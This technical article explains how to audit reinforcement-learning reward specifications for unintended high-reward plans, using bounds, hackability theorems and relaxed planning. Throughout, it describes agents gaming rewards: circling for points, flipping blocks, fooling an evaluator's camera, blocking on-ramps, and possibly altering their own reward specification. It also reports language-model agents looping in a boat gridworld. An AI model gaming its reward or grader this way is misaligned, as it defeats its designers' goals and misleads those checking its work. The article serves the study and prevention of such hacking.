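# Detecting unintended high-reward plans in reward specifications before deployment

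## What an audit of a reward specification looks for

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error, receiving a number after each action and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that assigns these numbers is the reward specification. It only approximates what the designer wants, called the intended objective, so an agent can score well while failing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they had collected around 60 examples by then. An audit of a reward specification tries to find such behaviour before anyone trains or deploys an agent.

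OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, a boat race. In the video game CoastRunners, most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would measure racing well enough, and trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its score averaged 20 per cent above that of human players. According to OpenAI, no boat that completes the course in the normal way can score as much.

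OpenAI discovered the lagoon strategy by training the agent and watching it. An auditor would want to find it before training, using only the scoring rule and the game.

### Plans, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of an agent in an environment needs only a few terms.

- A Markov decision process, M = (S, A, T, R, s₀), consists of the states S the world can be in, the actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a starting state s₀. What happens next depends on the current state and action and not on how the agent got there.
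- A plan, a₀, a₁, a₂, …, is a sequence of actions from the starting state.
- A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A policy can react to luck along the way; a plan can't.
- The return, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, is the total reward that a plan or policy collects.
- The discount, 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh bring in a discount below 1 for tasks with no natural end, such as monitoring a server.

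When outcomes depend on chance, an audit compares expected returns, J(π) = E[G]. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definitions. It evaluates a reward function independently of the learning algorithm that will later optimise it, which makes it possible to audit the function before training.

### Formulas, reward models and graders

Reward specifications come in three forms, and they differ in how far an auditor can see into them.

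When a reward is a written formula, an auditor can read every term but may still miss its consequences. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) gives such a formula for a grid game in which a robot crosses an island: 100 for never being in the water, 50 for reaching the goal at some point, and a constant penalty of 1. The CoastRunners score was also a formula, as was the reward in a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues recount. Researchers in that task wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

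A learned reward model is a neural network trained, usually on human comparisons, to predict how good an outcome is. People use these models because judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it, but the network can be badly wrong about outcomes nobody checked. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) deals with a reward model that scores a robot's candidate actions from an imagined video of their result. It adds a risk auditor, a second model trained on cases where the predicted value was high, the value of the matching real execution was low, and the gap between them was large.

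A grader, such as a test suite that runs on submitted code or a language model that acts as judge, scores finished work. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observe that reasoning models trained on automatically checkable rewards have brought subtler forms of hacking than older reward models did. Thorough checking costs money, so *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) pairs a weak verifier, which supplies the reward, with a stronger one that re-checks answers within a budget.

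### Comparing U(B) with I

Let I be the return of the intended plan, and let B be the set of unwanted plans, those that fail the intended objective. The auditor wants to know whether any plan in B earns I or more. Checking every plan is impractical even in small problems, since a hundred moves with four choices each make about 10⁶⁰ plans. The auditor instead computes a number U(B) that the return of no plan in B can exceed, typically by solving a relaxation, a simplified problem that permits everything the real one permits and more.

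If U(B) is below I, no unwanted plan earns as much as the intended one. That is a certificate. If U(B) is at or above I, nothing follows yet, because the excess may come from a real loophole or merely from slack in the calculation. The auditor then has to search. A concrete plan w in B with a return of at least I is a witness, and it settles the matter the other way. The quantities always stand in this order:

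G(w) ≤ the best return in B ≤ U(B)

Searching raises the lower bound on the best unwanted return and better bounding lowers the upper bound, so together they narrow the range in which that return can lie.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, rebuilt the boat race as a board game small enough to audit by hand. The boat moves one cell per step for 100 steps. Each step costs 1, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow earns 3, with no discount. Arrow tiles alternate with plain corners around the track, so a boat that sails clockwise enters one every second step and collects 50 × 3 − 100 = 50. That is I. (The clockwise run in Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, has a return of 10 and 20 clockwise moves, which is the same rate.)

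Let B be the plans that never get round the track. If we ignore the board's layout, we get a crude bound of U(B) = 200, because no step can net more than 3 − 1 = 2. This is far above 50, so it settles nothing. The layout gives a tighter bound, because no two arrow tiles touch. The boat can therefore enter one at most every second step, and U(B) drops to 50. A certificate needs a bound below 50, and no such bound exists. A boat that steps onto an arrow tile, steps back off and repeats this for the whole episode also enters an arrow tile 50 times and also earns 50. This witness reaches the bound, so further search can't find a better plan in B.

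A tie is still a problem, though it may sound milder than what happened in CoastRunners, because an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to prefer the lap. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such alternatives can lie close together. Its method starts from one trained network and moves the weights in directions that barely change the network's outputs. In reinforcement learning, this produced policies with comparable return but different behaviour, including some that hacked the reward.

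Suppose the designer adds one line: the boat loses 3 whenever it backs off an arrow tile against the arrow. The clockwise plan never does this, so I stays at 50. For a boat that never gets round the track, the gains and losses from going back and forth cancel, and it can finish at most four arrow tiles ahead of where it began. So U(B) = 4 × 3 − 100 = −88. This bound is far below 50, so it certifies, without any search, that no such boat can match the clockwise plan. Leike and colleagues make a related diagnosis of the original flaw. They say the reward is not "potential shaped", which roughly means that it gives credit for progress without taking the credit back when the agent undoes the progress.

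Bad behaviour alone is not enough to make a plan a witness. Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play this game and rewrite its own instructions between rounds, with the visible reward as its only feedback. It began by sailing clockwise, for a return of 10, and in the median run ended by sailing the wrong way, for a return of −5. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but it doesn't meet the definition used here, because the reward specification ranked the two plans correctly and the model still drifted to the worse one.

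Çağatan and Zhao cut episodes to 50 steps in the runs they report, which by the same count lowers the maximum return to 25. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which sailed laps, averaged 24.07, close to that maximum. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43, and in the run they display it entered a two-cell loop only after step 36. That run earned too little to be a witness, but the same loop started at the first step would be one.

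A search that finds nothing proves much less than a certificate does. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with flawed rewards and found that more capable agents often earned more flawed reward and less true reward than weaker agents. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly when capability reached a threshold. An auditor whose search is weaker than the eventual agent can therefore miss unintended plans that the agent would find.

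A certificate shows only that no unwanted plan is the best plan. An agent that stops learning early can still settle on an unwanted one, and the smaller the margin between U(B) and I, the less a designer should rely on the certificate.

### What the test needs and often lacks

The board game is easy to audit because its designers supplied a description of B and a complete model of the environment, both of which real tasks tend to lack.

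For B, Leike and colleagues wrote a hidden performance function R* to go with each visible reward R. For the boat, R* is clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion, and anyone who knows this can sort the plans. But they say that in real applications R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that neither the designer nor the agent can access it. Asking for B is also somewhat circular, because a designer who could list every unwanted plan could write the penalties into the reward specification and skip the audit. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) assumes that designers can't anticipate and penalise all misbehaviour in advance, and looks for ways to cope with that.

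A partial description is easier to obtain. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) represents what a user expects as states that the agent should reach, and an auditor could then define B as every plan that fails to reach them. However, the certificate covers only the plans that the description covers. On the original board, "never gets round the track" leaves out the plan in which the boat sails a single lap and then shuffles on one tile for the rest of the episode, which also earns 50.

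Errors in the model of the environment can be harder to notice. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues trace this to wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics, and add that such assumptions are mostly details that never occurred to the designer. If an auditor of CoastRunners had assumed that each target gives its reward only once, circling in the lagoon would have looked worth only three targets, and the resulting certificate would have been valid for the model but useless for the actual game. Leike and colleagues built another game in which the agent waters tomatoes and can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. A bound derived from a model that omits the bucket would not cover that plan.

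The problem is worse for agents that act outside a simulator. Their reward specification is stored on a computer or in someone's head, and the agents may be able to change it. A model that treats the specification as fixed leaves out any plan that involves changing it.

### Auditing without a description of B

An auditor who can't describe B can instead search for the plans with the highest return and inspect them. This can work because it is easier to recognise a bad outcome than to describe all bad outcomes in advance. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, warns that checking the score isn't enough, because the score goes up when an agent games it. It advises logging every full trajectory, with each component of the reward, and reading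 the behaviour.

Knox and colleagues offer two checks that make the judging less dependent on impressions. In the first, the auditor takes two trajectories that people rank without hesitation and checks whether their returns fall in the same order. In the second, the auditor edits a suspicious trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then compares the returns of the two versions. If the original earns more, there is probably a loophole. Both checks require people to judge only the plan at hand, not to define B as a whole.

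Those judgements can also be wrong. In a grasping task that Krakovna and colleagues cite, a robot hand hovered between the camera and the object, and the human evaluator took this for a grasp. Sometimes no fact settles whether an unforeseen plan is a welcome one. The Go program AlphaGo startled experts with Move 37 in its match against Lee Sedol, and that move was unforeseen in much the same way as the flipped block. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

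Bounds are still somewhat useful here, because the auditor can bound the return of all plans, wanted and unwanted, and compare that bound with I. On the original board, the argument about every second step did not depend on B, so no plan can return more than 50. No plan beats the lap, and the auditor only has to look for ties. In a larger problem, the gap between the overall bound and I at least shows the most by which an unwanted plan could exceed I.

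### Two faults that look similar

Some agents misbehave even though their reward specification is correct. One was trained on a platform game in which it had to get a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end and ignored the coin unless it happened to bump into it. It had learned a goal that coincided with the reward during training. An audit of the reward specification would correctly find nothing wrong.

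A grader can also err by rejecting correct work. Suppose a test suite requires the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the task description. A correct program then earns nothing, while bad programs earn what they did before, so I falls and the returns in B stay the same. This can mislead an audit, because if I falls low enough, bad plans that used to earn too little become witnesses. When U(B) exceeds I, it therefore makes sense to check whether a reference solution, a known correct answer, gets full marks from the grader before looking for exploits.

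## What theorems say about whether unintended high-reward plans exist

Designers would not need an audit if they could choose a reward specification that simplifies what they want and still has no unintended high-reward plans. Several papers examine whether such specifications exist. They call the reward specification the proxy and represent the intended objective as another reward function, the true reward.

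### One inverted pair is enough

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite ways:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

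The original boat game has an inverted pair, two plans that the visible reward and the hidden measure of clockwise motion rank in opposite order. The boat that shuffles on one arrow tile earns 50 but makes no net progress. A boat that sails clockwise but wastes two moves against a wall enters 49 arrow tiles and advances 98 cells, but earns 49 × 3 − 100 = 47.

An inverted pair is easier to find than a witness because both of its policies can earn less than the intended plan. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict test because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through, or whether it will reach the best one. If two rewards pass the test, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

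A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if either reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same return, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically. The theorems concern whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

### Why almost every proxy fails

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true reward is 1 per room, written (1, 1, 1). Under the proxy (1, 0, 0), cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, but the true returns are 1 and 2, so the two plans form an inverted pair. Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), which ignores only the kitchen, none of the eight possible cleaning plans form an inverted pair.

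The proxy (1, 1, 0) stops being safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5, its expected proxy return is 1.0 and its expected true return is 1.5. Changing the probabilities to 0.6 for the attic, 0.5 for the bedroom and 0.3 for the kitchen raises the proxy return to 1.1 but lowers the true return to 1.4.

The same move works for almost any two rewards, because return is linear in a policy's occupancy measure. This is the list F of how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

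J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

We can therefore picture each policy as a point and each reward as an arrow, with the return measuring how far the point lies along the arrow. Let u and v be the proxy and true rewards scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. If a policy's point moves a small distance in the direction u − v, the proxy return changes in proportion to u · (u − v) = 1 − cos θ, and the true return changes in proportion to v · (u − v) = cos θ − 1. Unless θ is zero, the proxy return goes up and the true return goes down.

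In a real environment, the occupancy measure can't shift in every direction, since an agent can't leave a room more often than it enters it. The comparison of u and v therefore has to ignore any difference between them that no change of policy can reveal. The argument works for any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that such small changes in policy shift the occupancy measure in all the available directions, so two rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent are hackable on any such set. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions but makes no assumption about how actions lead from one state to the next.

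The set of all policies contains an open subset. Skalse and colleagues show that two smaller sets do too, so the inversions remain even if a designer considers only the policies in one of them. The first set contains the policies within ε of the best proxy return, for any ε above 0. A designer might consider only these on the grounds that a good learning algorithm won't settle on the others. The second set contains the nearly deterministic policies, which take one action with probability at least δ in every state, for any δ below 1.

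### Finite sets of policies

Restricting the audit to finitely many policies helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, every reward function has at least one other non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to it and is unhackable with respect to it.

For example, if the robot must clean exactly one room and the true reward is (1, 2, 3), gradually raising the attic's reward makes it tie with the bedroom's at (2, 2, 3). Raising it further reverses their order. The reward (2, 2, 3) is the partner because it makes two rooms tie without reversing the order of any. The general proof uses the same method, moving a reward gradually towards its opposite and stopping at the first tie.

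*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. The simplest exception is a set of two policies. A second reward can only rank them the same way (equivalent), reverse them (hackable) or tie them (trivial). The correction rarely matters in practice, since three policies whose occupancy measures don't lie on one line are enough to meet the condition.

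*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the same work, shows that some infinite sets also allow unhackable partners. In the one-room example, (2, 2, 3) remains an unhackable partner if the robot can also toss a coin between the attic and the bedroom, because all such mixtures earn 2 under the proxy. It becomes hackable if the robot can include the kitchen in the mixture. Choosing the kitchen a quarter of the time and the attic otherwise earns 2.25 under the proxy, more than the bedroom's 2, but its true return is 1.5, less than the bedroom's 2.

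Plans of a fixed length form a finite set, so an audit of plans could in principle show that there are no inversions. However, the theorem only guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's proxy may not be one. Learning agents also explore by acting partly at random, and inversions are almost unavoidable among such randomized policies.

### Errors in the model of the environment

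The auditor's model of the environment can also cause inversions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two transition models (versions of the transition rule T) as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. The argument with arrows doesn't apply here, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities.

The proof instead compares the gradients of the return functions. A gradient at a policy is the direction in which a small change to the action probabilities raises the return fastest. If two return functions' gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small step can raise one return and lower the other. If the gradients point the same way throughout an open subset of policies, the two functions must rank all policies identically. This last step is the hard part of the proof, and it relies on each return being a ratio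 of polynomials in the action probabilities, so that agreement in one small region implies agreement everywhere.

The resulting theorem covers rewards and transition models together. Any two non-trivial, non-equivalent return functions have an inversion on any set containing an open subset, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case. The 2026 paper also extends their result on near-optimal and near-deterministic policies from rewards to transition models. So even if the reward is perfect, a simulator that disagrees with reality about the ranking of policies will reverse some pair, including a pair among the best ones. (The paper also gives a planning horizon short enough to keep such reversals below a chosen size.)

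The positive result for finite sets doesn't carry over. In the paper's counterexample, every transition model ranks three policies in the same order, so no non-equivalent partner exists. The failure is harmless in this case because an auditor using any transition model would rank the three policies correctly.

### How large the loss is

Checking whether any inversion exists is therefore a poor audit test, because almost every proxy has one. Both cleaning proxies, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), are hackable once the robot can randomise, but (1, 0, 0) is clearly worse. An agent that maximises (1, 1, 0) always cleans two rooms and can neglect only the kitchen, which loses 1 of the 3 available units of true return, whereas an agent that maximises (1, 0, 0) can neglect two rooms and lose 2. A useful audit has to measure this kind of loss or restrict the plans it considers.

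Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring inversions in which the true returns differ by less than some threshold, and weighting the rest by how likely an agent is to encounter them. They note that their definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. These are rarely a worry, since a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

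Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimise a proxy reward with increasing pressure and measure how far the true return ends up below its peak.

Their explanation is geometric. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. An optimiser moves in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a face, then has to change direction and move along it. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°, the true return almost always rises at first, but it can fall once the optimiser changes direction.

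For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic and a bedroom. Cleaning the attic earns 2 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom earns 1 under the proxy but −1 under the true reward, because it wakes a sleeping child. The angle between the proxy reward vector (2, 1) and the true reward vector (2, −1) is about 53°. Starting from no cleaning, the optimiser raises the probability of cleaning the attic twice as fast as that of cleaning the bedroom. The true return rises to 1.5, at which point the robot always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time. After that, the optimiser can increase the proxy reward only by making the robot clean the bedroom more often, which lowers the true return to 1.

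Karwowski and colleagues ran this kind of test on grid worlds, randomly generated environments and trees, with varying sizes, discounts and rewards. A drop occurred in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points. Nearly all of the reward pairs must have been hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, so in most cases an inversion existed but caused no drop during optimisation. The 19.3 per cent is not an estimate for rewards that people design, because Karwowski and colleagues drew reward functions at random and blended them to make the proxies.

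The paper also derives a rule for stopping optimisation early enough to avoid the drop. Any such rule needs a limit on how far the true reward can be from the proxy, since the proxy alone doesn't determine where the true return starts to fall.

### Bounds based on correlation

The angle between two rewards depends on all states and actions, including ones that no sensible policy would visit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the rewards under a reference policy, such as typical human behaviour. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

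Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate human traffic. The true reward is low total commute time and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under a standard model of human driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised the proxy, the autonomous cars learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the ramps stood still.

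Their main theorem limits how bad such a policy can be. Let g be its gain in proxy return over the reference policy and h its gain in true return, each in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. Then

h ≥ (1/r) · (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the reference policy's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows quickly when the policy spends time in places the reference policy rarely visits. For example, a policy that spends 10 per cent of its time where the reference policy spends 0.1 per cent has a χ² of about 9.8.

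The theorem can be used in reverse to get a U(B). Suppose r is 0.8 and B is the set of policies that are worse than the reference policy and have a χ² of at most 2. For these policies h is negative, so g must be below 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. If the intended policy gains more than 0.85 standard deviations on the proxy, no policy in B can match its proxy reward.

The theorem behind that certificate covers only policies that stay within the states the reference policy visits. If the reference policy for CoastRunners came from people who raced normally and never circled in the lagoon, the theorem would not apply to the lagoon strategy.

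Laidlaw and colleagues also used √χ² as a penalty during training, so that the agent gives up some proxy reward to stay near the reference policy. The table shows the median true return over five runs. In the chat task, they optimised a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
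|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language-model chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking, and the penalised version beat the reference policy. The conditions were favourable because the figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true return, and a designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength that way. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the last chat figure because they found that enough optimisation could hack the larger reward model too.

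Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the worst case exactly. They take every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, find the one under which a given policy does worst, and train the agent to maximise that worst-case return. Any such true reward consists of r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the remainder penalises the states and actions that the policy visits more often, relative to the reference policy, than their proxy reward would predict. This gives

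worst h = r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.8, χ² = 2 and g = 1, the worst-case gain is 0.20, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.19. A little algebra shows that both formulas become positive at the same g, so they give the same result as a pass-or-fail test of a given policy. The newer formula only makes the figure more exact.

The max-min method also gives an auditor the damaging reward. In a variant where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time, the worst-case weights show which features the policy neglects. The variant did less well when Liu and colleagues tested it on features it had not seen in training.

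Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true returns. Two details weaken this comparison as evidence about loopholes. First, they had to assume a value for r, and chose values between 0.3 and 0.9 by searching for the best worst-case return. Second, they excluded trajectories that reached states and actions the reference policy had never visited, and reported separately how often this happened. The correlation puts no limit on the true reward for those states and actions, so the worst case is unboundedly bad. An agent is also most likely to find an unanticipated loophole there.

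### What the theorems leave open about a particular reward

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem implies that the rewards are almost certainly hackable, but it doesn't show that they cannot be safely optimized. Skalse and colleagues also concede that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they count reward hacking in only five of the nine settings that Pan and colleagues built with deliberately flawed proxies.

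The correlation-based bounds come closer to an assessment of a given reward, but they depend on r. To estimate r, an auditor needs people to judge behaviour that the reference policy produces, and that behaviour may not include any use of a loophole.

In the boat game, a reward's correlation with clockwise progress under a reference policy can miss an unintended plan. The repaired reward, unlike the original, penalises backing off an arrow tile. Suppose that under the reference policy the boat sometimes stalls but never reverses. The two rewards then agree on everything the boat does, so they have the same correlation with clockwise progress, and an auditor cannot distinguish them using any statistic computed from these runs. Yet shuffling on one tile earns 50 under the original reward and −100 under the repaired one. To discover this, an auditor has to work out what the boat could do on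 that particular board.

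## How relaxed planning gives an upper limit on reward

Automated planning studies what an agent could do in a particular environment. Planning programs take a list of available actions and search for a sequence that reaches a goal. Many first solve a relaxation of the problem to guide the search, and an auditor can use the same relaxation to compute an upper bound on reward.

### Facts and actions

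Planners commonly describe the world in a notation called STRIPS, which Hoffmann (2003), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, sets out. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), the facts that must be true before it can happen. It also has add effects add(a), the facts it makes true, and delete effects del(a), the facts it makes false. Carrying out a in state s removes the deleted facts and puts in the added ones:

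s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Take a cleaning robot that has at most 8 steps and starts in a room with dirt on the floor.

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vacuum | dirt on floor | dirt in bag | dirt on floor | 3 |
| dump | dirt in bag | dirt on floor | dirt in bag | 0 |
| dock | nothing | docked | nothing | 10 |

Docking ends the episode. The designer wants the robot to vacuum once and then dock, which earns I = 13, and considers every other plan unwanted.

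The reward specification has a loophole, because the robot can dump the dirt back on the floor and vacuum it up again. Vacuuming four times and dumping three times in between takes seven steps, and docking on the eighth brings the return to 4 × 3 + 10 = 22. No plan earns more, since the robot must dump the dirt before it can vacuum again.

Anyone can spot this witness by hand. The example is useful for checking whether a program computes a high bound when the loophole is present and a low one when it is absent.

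### Ignoring the delete effects

The delete relaxation replaces every delete list with an empty one, so actions can add facts but never remove them. After the robot vacuums in the relaxed problem, the dirt is in the bag and also still on the floor, so the robot can vacuum again immediately. Its best relaxed plan is to vacuum seven times and then dock, which earns 7 × 3 + 10 = 31.

Every real plan is still possible in the relaxed problem. When the same plan runs in both problems, both start with the same facts. If the relaxed state contains every fact in the real state before an action, then the action's preconditions, which are true in the real state, are also true in the relaxed one, so the action is possible there too. The action adds the same facts to both states but removes facts only from the real one, so the relaxed state still contains every fact in the real state. The same reasoning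 applies to each later action until the plan ends.

Each action also earns the same reward in both problems, so the best relaxed plan must earn at least as much as the best real plan. This makes 31 an upper bound on the true maximum of 22.

The upper bound depends on how the auditor writes the model. In the calculation above, "dock ends the episode" is a fixed rule outside the list of effects. The auditor could instead have written it as a delete effect, with dock deleting a fact "robot is running" that every action needs. Because the relaxation ignores delete effects, the robot could then dock eight times for a return of 80, which is still a valid upper bound but a looser one.

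Other modelling choices make the bound invalid. The proof assumes that preconditions and rewards depend only on facts being true. Suppose the designer gave a reward of 1 for every step with no dirt on the floor. In the relaxed problem the dirt never leaves the floor, so the robot would never receive this reward, and the bound could fall below the reward of a real plan. The auditor can fix this by defining a separate fact for the clean floor, which the vacuum action adds. Penalties that apply while a fact is true also make the bound invalid, because the fact stays true in the relaxed problem. The auditor can leave these penalties out, since dropping a penalty can only raise the bound.

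### The relaxed planning graph

A planner explores the relaxed problem by building a relaxed planning graph, which consists of layers of facts and actions. For the robot, the planner builds the graph as follows.

1. The first fact layer, P₀, contains the facts that are true at the start, which here is only "dirt on floor".
2. The first action layer, A₀, contains every action whose preconditions are in P₀. These are vacuum and dock.
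3. The next fact layer, P₁, contains everything in P₀ plus everything those actions add, so it contains "dirt on floor", "dirt in bag" and "docked".
4. The next action layer, A₁, also contains dump, because there is now dirt in the bag. Dump adds "dirt on floor", which is already there, so P₂ is the same as P₁. Nothing new can appear in any later layer, and the planner stops.

Hoffmann shows that if the goal has not appeared by the time the layers stop growing, no relaxed plan reaches it, and so no real plan does either. If an unwanted plan needs a certain fact, such as the robot being in the neighbour's flat, and that fact never appears in the graph, the plan is impossible and the auditor can rule it out without calculating any rewards.

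Each new layer of the construction must add at least one new fact, so there can't be many more layers than facts. Deciding whether a relaxed plan exists therefore takes polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

To set an upper limit on reward, the auditor needs the best relaxed plan, which is harder to find than just any relaxed plan. Hoffmann's planner finds just any relaxed plan by working backwards through the layers from the goal and picking, for each fact required, some action that adds it. This gives a rough estimate of the distance to the goal, which is enough for the planner. But an auditor can't use the reward of an arbitrary relaxed plan as a limit, because a real plan might earn more.

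Finding the best relaxed plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem. Hoffmann calls it intractable, citing a 1994 result by Tom Bylander. One example is a problem where each action adds several facts and the agent must get all the facts with as few actions as possible. This is the set-cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem, and it is just as hard when no action deletes anything.

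An auditor who needs a fast answer can relax the problem further by taking the highest reward among the actions in each step's layer and adding these rewards up. The total is at least what the best relaxed plan earns, and it takes polynomial time to compute. For the robot, the total is again 31, provided the auditor keeps the rule that dock can only come last.

### Goals that pay once

Oversubscription planning is the kind of planning most like auditing a reward. The agent has more goals than it can achieve, each goal has a utility, and the planner searches for the most valuable final state reachable within a resource limit. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) gives the example of a Mars rover with a drone whose battery holds 20 units. Photographing two sites would be worth 25 but would use 24 units, so the best plan within the limit photographs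 only the more valuable site, for a utility of 15.

*Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search* (Domshlak and Mirkis, 2015) has a smaller example that is easy to relax by hand. A truck at A can drive to B and then to C. Two packages are waiting at B, and each is worth 1 if it ends up at C. Every drive, load and unload costs 1, and the budget is 4. Delivering one package takes four actions and delivering both takes six, so the highest achievable utility is 1.

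The delete relaxation gives an upper limit of exactly 1 here. The relaxed truck is still at A after it has driven to B, but this doesn't help because the truck never has to go back. The limit is much tighter than it was for the cleaning robot because a delivered package earns reward only once.

We can put the robot's reward in the same form by paying 3 if the dirt is in the bag at the end, instead of 3 for every vacuum, and still paying 10 for docking. *Automated Tactical Decision Planning Model with Strategic Values Guidance for Local Action-Value-Ambiguity* (Muller and Karpas, 2018) defines an action's net utility as the value of what it brings about minus the value of what it takes away. By this measure, vacuum is worth 3 and dump is worth −3, so dumping the dirt and vacuuming it up again gains nothing. The delete relaxation gives 13, which is also the true maximum, even though the robot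 can still dump.

Planners also use estimates that take less computation than finding the best relaxed plan, but not all of them are safe for an audit. One estimate, h_max, sets the cost of a fact to the cost of the action that adds it plus the cost of that action's most expensive precondition. Getting the truck to C costs 2 and getting a package onto the truck costs 2, so h_max estimates that a delivery costs 2 + 1 = 3, when it actually costs 4. An auditor who checks each package separately against the budget would conclude that both might arrive, which gives a loose but valid upper limit of 2 on reward.

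Another estimate, h_add, adds up the costs of all the preconditions. For a delivery it gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, because it counts the first drive twice. An auditor who relied on it would wrongly certify that no package can arrive within a budget of 4. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) uses h_add to choose actions in simulated runs, where an overestimate can make the planner choose worse actions but the estimate is not used as a proof.

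### Combining the bound with a search

Domshlak and Mirkis find the optimal plan with branch and bound. The planner stores the best plan it has found so far. For each unfinished plan, it computes an upper bound on the utility the plan can still reach with the remaining budget, and it drops the plan if this bound is no higher than the best plan's utility. When no unfinished plans remain, the stored plan is optimal. Muller and Karpas point out that the bound must never be lower than the utility a plan can actually reach, or the planner could drop the optimal plan.

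An auditor could stop such a search earlier, as soon as it finds a witness or every remaining bound on unwanted plans is below I.

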